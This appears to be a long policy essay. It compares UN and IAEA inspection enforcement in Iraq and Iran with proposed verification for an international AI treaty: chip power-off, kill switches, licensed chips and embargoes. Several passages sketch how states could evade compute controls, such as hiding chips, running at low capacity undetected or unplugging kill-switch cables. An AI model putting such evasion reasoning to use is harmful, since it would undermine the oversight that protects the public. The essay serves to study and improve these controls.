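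Aita (2003), in *Blix Says U.N. Weapons Inspections "Produced Little" Prior to War*, a report for a US government news service, stressed instead that more than 730 inspections had made "little progress" on Iraq's unaccounted-for weapons. Both descriptions are accurate. Inspectors could show that a building was empty, but they could not find records of what Iraq had destroyed in 1991. Investigators later concluded that Iraq had destroyed its chemical stockpile that year, so more inspections could not have found the missing weapons, though continuing to find nothing would have been stronger evidence that none existed.

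On March 7, 2003, Blix told the Council that he needed months to finish, not weeks or years. According to Blix's *Notes for the briefing of the Security Council* (2003), UNMOVIC inspected its last site on March 17 and left the next day, and the war began on March 19. Iraq cooperated with the withdrawal.

The threat of invasion had given inspectors access to nearly every site in Iraq, but it also put a time limit on the inspections. More than 200,000 soldiers could not wait near the border through the summer while inspectors finished their work, and the American government did not want to bring them home with Saddam still in power. Other governments could reasonably conclude from the war that admitting inspectors would not protect them from attack.

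### The Iran deal's 24 days

The governments that negotiated the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran tried to make inspectors' access enforceable without military force. Iran limited its uranium enrichment and accepted wider inspection, and in return the United Nations, the European Union and the United States lifted or suspended many of their sanctions.

Under the deal, inspectors could visit declared nuclear plants routinely. For undeclared sites, the IAEA first had to explain its concern and ask Iran to clarify. If the answer was inadequate, the agency could request access. It then had 14 days to agree with Iran on a visit or some other solution. After that, a Joint Commission had seven days to decide what Iran had to do, and Iran had three days to do it, for a total of 24 days.

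The commission had eight members: Iran, the United States, Britain, France, Germany, Russia, China and the European Union. It could order access with five votes and Iran had no veto, so the Americans and Europeans could order access even if Iran, Russia and China objected.

Critics said 24 days would give Iran time to clean up, but traces of uranium are harder to remove than most evidence. In 2003 Iran delayed sampling at a workshop for months and renovated it in the meantime, but the IAEA still found particles of enriched uranium. Small-scale work without nuclear material would be easier to hide, and digital evidence at a data centre would be easier still.

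### How snapback reversed the vote

To impose sanctions, the Security Council normally needs nine of its 15 votes and no veto from a permanent member. Either Russia or China could therefore have blocked sanctions on Iran by itself. Under snapback, the same voting rule applied to a resolution to keep sanctions lifted, so a single veto could bring them back.

Any state in the 2015 Iran nuclear deal could notify the UN Security Council that Iran was seriously failing to keep its commitments. The Council then had 30 days to pass a resolution that kept the old sanctions suspended. If it did not, six earlier resolutions came back into force. Any permanent member could veto the resolution, so Britain or France could restore the sanctions over Russia's objection.

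This made the threat believable, but it had three weaknesses. All the UN sanctions came back together, so snapback was a disproportionate response to a delayed visit or a missing camera. It could be used only once, because afterwards there were no suspended UN sanctions left to restore. And other countries still had to enforce the sanctions. At the IAEA's September 2026 Board meeting, Iran's ambassador pointed out that two permanent members of the Security Council had rejected the restoration (Najafi 2026, *Iran Statement at the IAEA BoG on Iran Safeguards Agreement*). At the same meeting, the Western governments called the restored resolutions a legal and operational reality, according to Farrey (2026, *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement in Iran*). Russian and Chinese customs officers are unlikely to enforce the sanctions.

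The designers also assumed that Iran would be the one to break the deal. In May 2018 Donald Trump withdrew the United States and restored American sanctions, although the IAEA had repeatedly reported that Iran was keeping its nuclear commitments. Iranian oil exports fell steeply. Iran could appeal to the remaining members, but they had no way to restore what it had lost.

The withdrawal damaged the inspection procedure as well. Without the United States, the Europeans had four votes on the Joint Commission and needed a fifth from Russia or China to order access. When Washington tried to trigger snapback in 2020, almost every other member of the Security Council replied that the United States had given up that right by leaving.

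### How inspectors lost access to Iran

Iran stayed within the deal's main limits for about a year after the American withdrawal, then gradually began to exceed them. It did not cut back inspectors' access until February 2021, under a law its parliament had passed after the assassination of a leading nuclear scientist.

The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026) reports that Iran stopped applying its Additional Protocol, an agreement that gives inspectors wider access to information and places, including undeclared ones. Iran also stopped giving early notice of new nuclear facilities. Inspectors lost access to the workshops that make centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium, and they can no longer say how many centrifuges Iran has.

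| Date | Event | Inspectors' access afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| May 2018 | The United States leaves the deal | Unchanged |
| February 2021 | Iran stops applying the Additional Protocol | Declared nuclear plants, but not centrifuge workshops or undeclared sites |
| June 2025 | Israel and the United States bomb nuclear sites | None at first |
| September 2025 | Iran and the IAEA agree on procedures in Cairo, and UN sanctions return | Many undamaged sites by November, no bombed ones |
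| February 2026 | The United States and Israel attack again | None at first |
| June to November 2026 | An interim peace accord fails, and the IAEA refers Iran to the Security Council | The Bushehr nuclear power plant only |

Inspectors still had good information about Iran's declared uranium when the bombing started on June 13, 2025. The IAEA estimated that Iran had 440.9 kilograms enriched to 60%, which is close to weapons grade, and had verified 432.9 kilograms of that, or 98%. Its guidelines call for checking such material every month, but by November 2026 nobody had checked it for 17 months. The agency believes that more than 200 kilograms remain at one site, according to The Straits Times' *IAEA board passes resolution reporting Iran to UN Security Council*. The strikes may have destroyed the rest, up to 240 kilograms, or someone may have moved it. If it survived, Iran could enrich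 it further and make about five bombs, by the agency's measure.

Satellite images could not replace inspectors on the ground. In February 2026 the IAEA told Iran that images showed regular traffic at the entrance to a tunnel complex in Isfahan where Iran had stored highly enriched uranium. The agency asked to go in and check. Iran replied that the site had suffered an illegal attack.

On September 9, 2026, the IAEA's Board of Governors voted by 23 to 3, with eight abstentions, to report Iran to the Security Council. Russia, China and Niger voted against. The decision rested on a finding of non-compliance made on June 12, 2025, the day before the Israeli attack and so before the dispute over bombed sites. That finding concerned undeclared nuclear material and activities that Iran had failed to explain for years.

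A similar referral in 2006 led to several rounds of UN sanctions, according to the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026). Russia and China had voted for those sanctions, but in 2026 they joined Iran in condemning the referral. Ali Vaez of the International Crisis Group called it "an exercise in futility" in Khaleej Times' *IAEA board refers Iran to UN Security Council over nuclear 'non-compliance'* (2026). Rafael Grossi, the head of the IAEA, addressed the Council on October 27 and asked Iran for access without further delay, as reported in Al-Monitor's *UN nuclear watchdog chief urges Iran to grant access* (2026). Inspectors still had no access in November.

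Inspectors visited Bushehr from September 12 to 15. It appears to be the only facility they have inspected since the attacks of February 2026. In November 2025, the IAEA (2025) told its Board that inspectors had been to many undamaged facilities. Newsday's *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed* (2026) overlooks those visits when it calls Bushehr the only facility inspected since June 2025.

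### Stonewalling or self-defence?

The United States, Britain, France and Germany accused Iran of "stonewalling" on November 19, 2026. They said there was no technical reason to keep inspectors out and that inspectors had long been ready to return (Murphy, 2026, *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume*). They also argue that Iran is never allowed to suspend its inspection agreement, which is separate from the 2015 deal and remains in force.

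Iran argues that inspectors could help its enemies bomb it again. According to The Straits Times' *Iran rules out UN inspections of damaged nuclear sites until war ends*, Deputy Foreign Minister Kazem Gharibabadi said the request to see damaged plants was probably meant to assess how well American weapons had worked. Iran also told the IAEA it was worried about confidentiality after the US military offered up to $20 million for information on Iran's nuclear programme. *Iran’s Nuclear Standoff*, published in Savage Minds, a newsletter sympathetic to Tehran, reports that Iran has accused Grossi of passing sensitive information to the United States and Israel, but offers no evidence for this.

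The worry is reasonable even if Grossi has done nothing wrong. An inspector who finds 200 kilograms of uranium behind a collapsed tunnel entrance has to report it, and the attackers would want that information. One of them, the United States, sits on the IAEA's Board. Iraq's experience with UNSCOM and Trump's public threats to attack again make the fear more plausible.

Inspections did not prevent the attacks on Iraq in 2003 or Iran in 2025, although the Jewish Press editorial *Debunking Iran's Most Recent Nuclear Inspection Stonewall* (2026) argues that transparency is the surest protection against attack. UNMOVIC was working in Iraq until two days before the invasion. In June 2025 inspectors had to cancel their first visit to a new enrichment plant at Isfahan because the strikes began that day. Iran's secrecy since then has not protected it either.

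However, fear of another attack does not explain everything Iran has refused. Iran has kept inspectors out of ten declared facilities that the 2025 strikes did not damage. It did let them into Bushehr, whose three units were also undamaged, even though it had reported attacks on that site in March and April 2026. Iran's claim that access is physically impossible does not explain every refusal either. In February 2026 the IAEA offered to begin with the design of the new Isfahan plant, which it could examine in Tehran without sending inspectors to a bombed site, and Iran did not agree. Fear of targeting could explain that refusal, because the IAEA does not know exactly where the plant is and the plans might have revealed its location.

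Bushehr is the one site inspectors can still visit, and it is also where refusing them could most directly reduce Iran's electricity supply. Russia supplies fuel for the working power station there, and the Non-Proliferation Treaty forbids exporting nuclear fuel to a country like Iran without international safeguards. Iran might therefore lose that fuel if it kept the inspectors out, though it has never given this as its reason for admitting them.

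Iran's legal case is weaker than its practical one. Najafi relied on two rules in the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties that apply when carrying out a treaty has become impossible or circumstances have fundamentally changed. He also said that Iran had neither stopped nor suspended its obligations, although its president had signed a law in July 2025 suspending cooperation. Damage to a tunnel may make it impossible to enter for a while, but Iran can still tell the IAEA in writing what was inside.

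Iran's conditions have changed several times. In August 2026 it wanted an agreed protocol for inspecting bombed sites in wartime, according to Press TV's *Iran blocks IAEA inspections of attacked nuclear sites until new protocol established* (2026). By mid-November it wanted a permanent end to the war and its other conditions met. At the end of November its nuclear chief, Mohammad Eslami, said the IAEA could not demand inspections while refusing to condemn the strikes, according to The Times of Israel's *Iran says UN watchdog cannot demand inspections without condemning strikes* (2026). A government that mainly wanted safe inspections would probably have kept to the first demand. But the war continued, and Iran may be using one of the few things it has left to bargain with.

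### Snapback, strikes or earlier decisions?

Inspectors had already been shut out of the bombed sites for three months when UN sanctions returned in late September 2025, so the return of sanctions, known as snapback, is a poor explanation for that loss of access. Snapback also didn't end all inspections elsewhere. IMNA's *IAEA Confirms Resumption of Nuclear Inspections in Iran* reports that IAEA head Rafael Grossi said in November that Iran had opened almost all the undamaged facilities in Tehran.

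Reimposing sanctions may still have prevented inspections from recovering. Britain, France and Germany triggered the 30-day process on August 28 and offered to delay the sanctions if Iran restored access, accounted for its uranium and resumed talks with Washington. Twelve days later, apparently in response to the threat, Iran signed the Cairo agreement on how inspections could resume. Iran declared the agreement void once the sanctions were back and formally ended it in November after another critical Board resolution, according to the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Passes Resolution on Iran*. The lost opportunity may have been small, though. Dawn reported that Iran had insisted from the start that the agreement itself "does not create access".

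The strikes fit the timing much better. The IAEA stopped all inspection at the start of both attacks, for the inspectors' safety. In a statement published by the IAEA (2025), Grossi called the first suspension inevitable. But the strikes cannot explain the gaps that already existed. Inspectors had lost access to the centrifuge workshops more than four years earlier, and the IAEA had been investigating undeclared sites in Iran since 2019.

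Earlier decisions explain those gaps but not the sudden loss of 2025. The American withdrawal removed much of Iran's reward for cooperating, yet inspectors kept their wider access for another 33 months. After Iran cut that access in 2021, inspectors knew less about centrifuges and undeclared sites but could still measure the uranium at declared plants. This loss of knowledge may have fed suspicion and made an attack more likely. But Israel and the United States also had reason to worry about the stockpile of 60% enriched uranium that inspectors had verified.

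The most likely account combines all three. Iran chose to end the wider inspections after losing much of what it had received in return, and the attacks ended the routine ones. By late 2026 Iran already faced restored UN sanctions, American sanctions, a naval blockade and continued threats, so other governments had few penalties left to add. They were also offering little that Iran trusted.

Threatened resolutions also seem to have worked better than adopted ones. In September 2021 Western governments dropped a planned rebuke after Iran agreed to prolong some monitoring, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *France Says IAEA Governors Must Help Send Strong Message to Iran*. The Board censured Iran in June and November 2024, and after the first vote the Western powers complained that Iran had responded with threats and delay, according to The Iran Primer's *IAEA Board Censures Iran Over Nuclear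 Program* (2024). The evidence is thin, partly because governments are more likely to vote when bargaining has already failed.

### When opening the gate is worth it

A simple calculation helps to explain why similar threats opened Iraq in 2002 and failed in Iran in 2026. Suppose a state will admit inspectors if

rB + (a₀ − a₁)A ≥ E.

B is the value of the benefits at stake, such as trade or relief from sanctions, and r is how much admitting inspectors raises the state's chance of having them. A is the damage an attack would do. The chance of an attack is a₀ if the state refuses inspectors and a₁ if it admits them. E is the harm inspection does to the state through exposed secrets and disruption.

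The table uses invented values of B = 40, A = 100 and E = 10.

| Situation | r | a₀ | a₁ | Value of opening up | Does the state admit inspectors? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benefits depend on access, no threat of attack | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 20 | Yes |
| Benefits hardly depend on access, no threat of attack | 0.1 | 0 | 0 | 4 | No |
| Opening up halves the risk of attack | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 34 | Yes |
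| Attack is equally likely either way | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 4 | No |
| Benefits depend on access, but inspection helps the attacker | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.65 | 5 | No |

Even a frightening threat works only if the state can reduce the danger by admitting inspectors, as Iraq could still hope to do in late 2002. If inspectors would make an attack more likely, even a decent reward may not be enough. In the last row, admitting them would have to raise the chance of receiving the benefits by at least 63 percentage points.

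The state therefore needs something it wants and could lose by refusing. Iran had that in 2016, when opening up brought sanctions relief, and may still have it at Bushehr. Sanctions that will stay whatever the state does give it no reason to cooperate, as Albright's 1997 statement illustrates. The state must also stand to lose something by leaving the agreement, since North Korea announced its withdrawal in 1993 rather than admit the inspectors.

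**Agreement among the major powers** affects whether a state expects to lose anything by refusing inspectors. All 15 members of the Security Council supported Resolution 1441, so Iraq had no major power to help it keep inspectors out. Iran can still trade with China and count on Chinese and Russian vetoes. Agreement on inspections is not enough to prevent war, however, as the same Council split over the invasion of Iraq four months later.

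**Safety for the inspected state** means that admitting inspectors does not make an attack easier or more likely. It may be the hardest condition to meet. The IAEA's members had declared decades earlier that attacking peaceful nuclear facilities violates international law, but the declaration did not stop the strikes.

The state also needs **a reward for opening up** that it trusts the others to deliver. After an interim peace accord in June 2026, Grossi said the accord required inspections, while Iran wanted a final deal and an end to sanctions first, according to The Express Tribune's *Iran deal grants access to nuclear inspectors, IAEA chief says* (2026). The fighting resumed within weeks. In November the IAEA suggested "incremental steps" instead, Arab News reported. Small exchanges make sense when neither side trusts the other, because each loses less if the other breaks a promise.

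Evidence from two countries cannot prove that these conditions are sufficient, or that all of them are necessary. Iraq gave inspectors excellent access in 2002 with little prospect of a reward, and that access lasted 16 weeks. The calculation also treats a government as one careful decision-maker, but Saddam apparently wanted to keep Iran unsure whether he had chemical weapons while also trying to end sanctions.

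### Enforcing access under an AI agreement

The Security Council could not enforce inspections in the United States or China, since each would veto any sanctions against itself, and no one could credibly threaten to invade either country. An agreement between them would have to rely on benefits of the agreement that each would lose by refusing inspectors, most obviously the supply of advanced chips.

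Drafters can copy the reversed vote from snapback but should divide the penalty into smaller parts. For example, a state that refused an authorised visit could lose a tenth of its benefits each month unless the other members voted to stop the process. After three months it would still have 70% of them to protect. Restoring the benefits once it admitted inspectors would give it a reason to change its mind, which Iran lacked once snapback was complete. Monthly steps would be far too slow against a secret training run, so the first loss should come within days of the refusal.

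The clause also has to work if the strongest member leaves or breaks a promise. The Iran deal had a procedure for Iranian violations and almost none for American ones. An AI agreement could guarantee that one party's withdrawal would not end the others' benefits, or set aside some compensation in advance. Neither measure would help much if the country that left also made most of the chips.

Great powers have some protection from attack because they can retaliate. A smaller member with no nuclear weapons would worry more after what happened to Iran, especially under a draft like MIRI's that permits strikes. The parties could at least promise not to attack any site that is open to inspectors, and require a country that attacked one to give up its own benefits under the agreement. In a modest precedent, India and Pakistan agreed in 1988 not to attack each other's nuclear facilities, and they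 have exchanged lists of those facilities every January since 1992.

Finally, an agreement needs a rule for what happens after inspectors leave for their own safety. Najafi used the IAEA's withdrawal in June 2025 to argue that the agency had suspended inspections first. A clause could state that an evacuation does not suspend the host's obligations, let the secretariat decide when a site is safe enough, and require the host to send records and keep remote sensors running where possible. Without such a rule, an evacuation during a few days of bombing could lead to an absence as long as the one at Natanz and Fordow.

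## Making the use of chips depend on inspection

A government that turns inspectors away normally loses nothing unless other governments later agree to penalise it. Some proposals for AI agreements would let data centres run their chips only while monitors can verify what the chips are doing. A host that refused access would have to stop using the chips, even if nobody had proved a breach.

A state that refuses inspection starts losing money on the first day. If 20,000 H100s, worth $800 million, last four years, each idle day wastes almost $550,000 of their value, not counting lost customers. In the earlier calculation of when a state admits inspectors, making the use of chips depend on inspection raises r, the extent to which the state's benefits depend on access. But it also gives somebody the power to shut down part of another country's economy, possibly by mistake.

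### Power-off in the MIRI draft

Article VII of the MIRI draft requires continuous verification at every declared chip cluster. If the technical body judges that the available methods cannot provide enough assurance, the host must power the chips off, and inspectors must keep confirming that they stay off. The body can also impose milder limits, such as a cap on the chips' speed. Scher and colleagues present this arrangement as a reason to join, because a country may keep using its chips as long as others can check them.

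The draft applies the same logic elsewhere. Under Article IV, the technical body can reject a large training run if the host does not give it enough access to the data. Under Article VI, a factory must stop making AI chips if nobody can track its output.

The power to switch off chips is weak against the United States and China, because each could use its veto over the technical body to block an order to power off its own data centres. Article VII also provides for future chips that the Executive Council could disable remotely, but only by consensus. The two countries could therefore jointly switch off a third country's chips, but neither could lawfully switch off the other's. However, either country's inspectors can stop a large new training run by withholding their approval.

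Power-off is also hard to verify without the inspectors it is meant to replace. If a host expels them and says its chips are off, other governments have to check from outside, for example by measuring the building's heat. If satellites could not distinguish a centre that is off from one running at 10% of capacity, a site with 20,000 H100s could keep 2,000 of them on and complete a forbidden run in six days.

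Article VII of the draft sets no deadline for restarting chips that a host was mistakenly required to power off, and it provides no compensation. It covers only declared clusters, not undeclared chips, and allows less physical access at sensitive sites such as military data centres. Chips inside weapons would be even harder to inspect, and *Verification for International AI Governance* predicts severe political obstacles to detailed rules on mobile AI devices of that kind.

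### What happens after a dispute

If the Executive Council finds a violation, Article XI lets it demand that the violator give up hardware, which amounts to a permanent power-off. The demand again requires consensus. Scher and colleagues set deadlines of hours or days, hoping governments will wait for a ruling before acting alone.

If a government does not wait, Article XII lets it take protective actions against anyone trying to develop superintelligence, including seizing their chips. It should first use trade restrictions, asset freezes, visa bans or an appeal to the UN Security Council, except in emergencies. It must publish a statement naming its targets and the conditions on which it will stop. It must stop once the coalition certifies that the dangerous work has ended, or once the other side has verifiably surrendered or destroyed the chips. The other parties promise not to treat a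 proportionate action as a provocation and not to retaliate.

A government whose data centre has just burnt down is unlikely to keep that promise, especially if the evidence against it was wrong. Scher and colleagues reply that states will consider such attacks whatever a treaty says, and that writing down the conditions for them strengthens deterrence and may prevent misuse. They cite the strikes on Iran in June 2025 as a precedent, though those strikes ended inspectors' access to the bombed sites.

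The draft also tries to make any country that withdraws give up its chips. A party must give 12 months' notice and, in that time, move its large clusters and chip-making machines out of the country or make them permanently unusable. It can still face protective actions after it leaves. A small country might comply, but if the United States or China wanted to leave in order to build superintelligence, it would have a strong reason to keep its chips.

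### Plan A's switches

Plan A gives the United States and China each a way to shut down chips without the other's consent. The AI Futures Project calls this arrangement "mutually assured compute destruction". According to Astral Codex Ten, chips in monitored data centres would eventually carry cryptographic software that lets either country halt them at any time. Until that software is ready, the two countries could use cruder kill switches.

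*AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, a summary of an interview with Plan A's co-author Daniel Kokotajlo, describes another method. The United States would build new data centres in Mongolia and China would build some in Canada, where the rival could destroy them without bloodshed. This is meant to make progress reversible, because if the deal collapsed, the two countries would destroy the computing capacity they had added since it began.

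Unlike the MIRI draft, this arrangement would not let China veto an American halt, so China would have to rely on American restraint. A country that used the switch would lose its own capacity too, which should discourage frivolous use but makes the switch far too drastic a response to 600 missing chips. A software halt, which a government can reverse, could fill part of the gap between monitoring and irreversible destruction if the agreement allowed a country to stop a single site for a few days.

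Neither method covers undeclared chips. Kokotajlo expects a covert project on smuggled chips to fall behind the open projects, which is probably right while the open projects are running. But suppose each country declares about five million H100s and one of them hides another 75,000 (1.5%). If a dispute then leads both countries to halt all their declared chips, the hidden chips would be the largest working cluster in either country, and could perform 10²⁶ FLOP in about 16 days.

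Destroying only the capacity added since the deal would avoid most of this problem, because both countries would keep their older chips. That protection would fade as those chips wore out, although hidden chips of the same age would wear out too.

Ordinary devices are less of a worry. Plan A estimates, according to Astral Codex Ten, that training one frontier model would take 5–10% of the world's phones and computers, which no government could link together in secret.

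### Chips that need a licence

Scher and colleagues mention a third design in their notes on withdrawal but leave it out of their draft. Every new AI chip would leave the factory with a lock and need regular approval from several countries to keep working. For example, the chip could contain a 30-day countdown. Each approving country would send a digitally signed message for that particular chip, and the chip would check the signatures and restart the countdown. If any message was missing by the end of the countdown, the chip would stop working.

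An operator can defeat a simple kill switch by unplugging the cable that carries the signal, but doing the same to a chip that needs a licence stops the chip. Licensing can therefore stop a smuggled chip in an unknown warehouse, provided the factory fitted the lock and nobody has found a way around it. It does not work on chips sold before the rule began, unless their owners let someone add a lock.

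Licences would suit the case of the 600 missing chips well. The monitors know which serial numbers are missing, so the approving countries can stop renewing the licences for those chips. If the chips have burnt out, nobody loses anything. If a clerk recorded them at the wrong site, the host can show them to the inspectors and get new licences. If someone has hidden them, they stop working within 30 days, wherever they are.

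A 30-day licence is long enough for 600 H100s to complete one forbidden run, and for 10,000 to complete 25. A seven-day licence would stop the 600 before they finished one. But short licences make technical faults more damaging. If renewals are spread evenly and the approving countries' computers fail for a day, about 3% of chips stop under a 30-day licence, 14% under a seven-day licence and all of them under a one-day licence.

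A government could hurt its rival by delaying the paperwork, and the delay could look like a technical fault. The agreement could reduce this danger by accepting any two of three signatures, from the host, the rival and the technical secretariat. The host would still need another signature to renew its licences, but the rival could not stop the chips alone.

In an invented example, the rival and the secretariat each have an independent 5% chance per year of wrongly withholding their signature. The chance that both do so in the same year is 0.25%. However, a justified halt also requires both to withhold. If each independently did so after 90% of real breaches, the chips would stop after 81% of them. The secretariat would also need real independence. If it always followed Washington, China would be no safer than if the United States alone could stop the chips.

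### Control over new chips

Stopping the supply of new chips is easier than stopping the use of existing ones, because few companies can make advanced chips. Scher and colleagues note that the Taiwanese company TSMC makes around 90% of the most advanced logic chips, the main processors in AI hardware. Only the Dutch company ASML makes the lithography machines needed to produce them, and two or three companies dominate production of the specialised memory.

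The MIRI draft uses this concentration in three ways. It normally allows sales of AI chips to members but not to non-members. It controls chip-making machines more strictly, requiring the Executive Council's consensus even for sales between members, because a machine can supply a country with chips for many years after the country leaves the agreement. The Council may also limit how many AI chips the world makes each year, so that no country can stockpile them and then withdraw.

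However, an embargo on new chips works slowly. The table is based on the assumptions that chips last four years and that a country's stock is evenly spread by age.

| Measure | Declared chips lost after a week | After 30 days | After a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Embargo, no chip-making at home | 0.5% | 2% | 25% |
| Embargo, home factories replace half of worn-out chips | 0.2% | 1% | 13% |
| Refusal to renew 30-day licences | 23% | 100% | 100% |
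| Remote halt | 100% | 100% | 100% |

An embargo may persuade a government that plans years ahead, but it adds almost no pressure during a dispute over one training run. It does not stop undeclared chips from running, although it makes them harder to replace. An embargo imposed by mistake does little damage at first and is simple to lift.

China can also reduce the damage by making its own chips. TokenFeed's *China plans 295B AI network that politely declines Nvidia*, citing Bloomberg, reports that nine Chinese AI chips have passed a government security review for use in sensitive sectors. The United States and its partners hold much of the remaining leverage, so China would see a clause based on chip supply as one-sided.

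Both proposals would address this by placing inspectors in the factories, wherever they are. Chinese chips would then go to monitored data centres like any others, and could carry the same locks. This works until the host country expels the factory inspectors too. In the first week after that, a factory making 500,000 H100-equivalents a year would produce about 9,600 unmonitored chips, enough to complete a forbidden training run in 29 hours.

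The leverage is less reliable if governments also use chip sales for other purposes. Early in 2026 the Trump administration drafted a rule that would have required even close allies to invest in American data centres before buying large numbers of AI chips. The administration withdrew the plan on March 13, according to Reuters' *US Withdraws Plan to Further Burden Close Allies Wanting AI Chips* (2026). A country that expects new commercial demands whenever it needs chips has less reason to believe that it will keep getting them if it obeys inspectors.

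Some of the paperwork for tracking chips already exists. Astral Codex Ten reports that American rules from January 2026 require chipmakers to check their customers' identity and physical security and to have an outside laboratory confirm their chips' performance. The blogger cites these rules in response to the charge that Plan A would create a surveillance state, and argues that the plan would mostly bring more forms and inspections for a few large companies, much as drug regulation does for makers of addictive medicines.

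### How much of this works in 2026

In October 2023 the American government raised the idea of locks inside chips when it asked industry for ways to stop chips from being diverted, and got a lukewarm response, according to ChinaTalk's *EMERGENCY EDITION*. Scher and colleagues cite a 2024 estimate that mechanisms able to withstand a capable state would take two to five years, and weaker ones some months. In 2025 they knew of no significant progress since that estimate.

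Work in 2026 has focused more on equipment around the chips. The working paper *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* describes devices that tap the network cables and record what passes through. Evaluators then check a random sample of the records on computers with no outside connection. The system also needs guards or cameras, and a way to wipe the chips' memory. It would give a technical body better grounds for deciding whether chips may run, but someone would still have to enforce a decision to stop them.

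Even the monitoring is unfinished. *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?* describes how well such checks would have to perform to be convincing, and its author knew of no prototype that met that standard. Amodo Design's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development* is more optimistic and describes a field that is developing basic components and pilot systems. In August, *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, by Fist, Khan and colleagues, still urged the American government to speed up the development of verification technology.

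Money does not seem to be the obstacle. The summary of Kokotajlo's interview puts the initial hardware at less than $10 billion, and later spending at perhaps 0.1–1% of the cost of each new data centre. According to hardlyworking1's *Executive summary*, Plan A accepts that slow progress on verification would make the plan riskier and more expensive, but still favours it.

An agreement signed now would have to rely on circuit breakers, unplugged cables and inspectors who watch them. It could give a resident inspector the right to trip the main breaker, but at a site in the host's own country, the host's guards could keep the inspector from reaching it.

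### If a state no longer wants the deal

In *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, Friedman accepts that data centres and chip production are fairly easy to observe, but considers the politics a separate problem. Monitors can show that China is obeying the rules without giving China any reason to continue. Friedman also objects that Plan A treats Canada and Mongolia as convenient places rather than countries with interests. A Canadian government might refuse to let America destroy Chinese property on its soil, or demand something in return.

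A switch partly answers the first objection, because even a government that has stopped believing in the deal would lose chips by leaving. It cannot deter a government that values a lead in AI more than all the chips it would lose. Plan A does not assume that the deal will last forever. Astral Codex Ten points to the collapse of New START and the Iran deal, and says the United States and China should aim to get what they need from an agreement within a decade or two.

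If the deal ends sooner, the world may be in more danger than if there had been no deal. Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* argues that the plan lets chips pile up while holding back their most dangerous use, so a later race could be much faster. How much this matters depends on the danger without a deal. A faster race adds little danger if an AI race would cause human extinction with 99% probability anyway, but it could make things far worse if that probability is 10%.

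Plan A's answer is to destroy the chips added since the deal, but that leaves knowledge of new algorithms intact. *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder* notes that companies would publish new algorithms even when the rules forbade using them, so a country that left the deal could adopt all of them almost at once. If those algorithms made each chip ten times as productive, the country could do ten times as much with its old chips as when the deal began.

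A very efficient algorithm could make every switch described here irrelevant. One commenter on the AI Futures Project's announcement pointed out that both governments could then secretly run powerful systems on hidden chips. A reply noted that Plan A is also meant to slow algorithmic progress. The MIRI draft goes further and bans much of the research on algorithms.

### Whether a switch could start a crisis

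Friedman warns that deliberately vulnerable data centres could tempt a government to seize, sabotage or destroy them during a false alarm. Nuclear submarines help keep the peace because they can survive a first attack and strike back. A data centre that a rival can disable lacks that protection, so its owner may feel pressure to use it before losing it.

The comparison needs care, because halting a rival's chips does not protect one's own. If the United States halts China's data centres, China can still halt America's, as long as its switch does not depend on a working data centre. Neither side therefore gains much by halting the other's chips first. Each would be more tempted to disable the other's switch. If American soldiers surrounded a data centre and cut the cable to Beijing, China would have a reason to use its switch while it still worked, and it might do the same if a storm had cut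 the cable.

Licences would remove much of that time pressure. Cutting the cable would only bring the chips closer to stopping, and the approving country would lose nothing by waiting a day to find out what had happened. The host could still try to break the locks, but this would take time and give it no advantage in the first hours of a dispute.

Governments may threaten each other's data centres even without an agreement. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) describe Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, a system of deterrence in which states sabotage any rival that makes a bid for dominance through AI. In *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, thezvi treats Plan A's arrangement as a version of the same idea. A software halt that the owner can reverse is much less dangerous than a missile or a computer virus that might spread. But if a halt is easy to order, governments may use it more often,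 including over disputes that would never have led to sabotage.

False alarms are the most likely problem. In the earlier example, monitors raised about 20 false alarms a year. If each one stopped a centre with 20,000 H100s for five days, innocent hosts would lose about $55 million a year in idle chips. Waiting for a second, independent check before stopping a centre would reduce the expected loss to about $550,000. A halted centre might also be serving hospitals, so the first step should block large training runs while existing services continue, for instance by slowing the connections between groups of chips. That needs no new locks, but someone has to do it from inside the building.

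## Ending the extra inspection

An agreement also has to specify when the host may reconnect those chips and when the extra inspectors will leave. The host gains nothing by cooperating if the inspectors will stay regardless, as Iraq concluded in the 1990s. But if they will leave after a few weeks without incident, the prospect of extra inspection does little to deter cheating.

Step-down, the return from enhanced to baseline inspection, can depend on a date, a list of corrective steps, a finding by the technical secretariat or a vote.

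| What ends enhanced inspection | Advantage | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| A fixed date | Nobody has to agree on anything | A cheat can wait for it |
| Completion of listed steps | The host can speed up its own release | The host may complete the steps and cheat in some other way |
| A finding by the secretariat | Experts can weigh evidence that the drafters did not foresee | Governments can put pressure on the secretariat |
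| A vote | Governments stand behind the result | Allies and rivals may ignore the evidence |

A fixed date takes no account of how much the inspectors have been able to see. Suppose that after a serious breach there is a 30% chance that the host is still cheating, and that each month's inspections would catch it 40% of the time. After n months in which inspectors find nothing, the chance that it is still cheating is

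0.3 × 0.6ⁿ / (0.3 × 0.6ⁿ + 0.7),

which is about 8% after three months and 2% after six. If the host delays visits and withholds records until the monthly chance of detection falls to 10%, six months still leave a 19% chance, and getting down to 2% takes 29 months. It is better to count completed inspections than months, so that a host that blocks a visit prolongs its own inspection.

The count of clean months should restart only when the host fails to explain an anomaly. If every anomaly restarted the count, an honest host with a 10% chance of a harmless anomaly each month would need almost nine months on average to reach six clean months in a row, and more than two years to reach twelve.

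For the 600 missing chips, the corrective steps could be to account for every serial number, correct the register and pass two full counts. The host must be able to complete these steps. A host that scrapped undeclared chips without keeping records can never produce them, so the secretariat needs authority to accept other evidence, such as electricity records that show when the chips stopped running.

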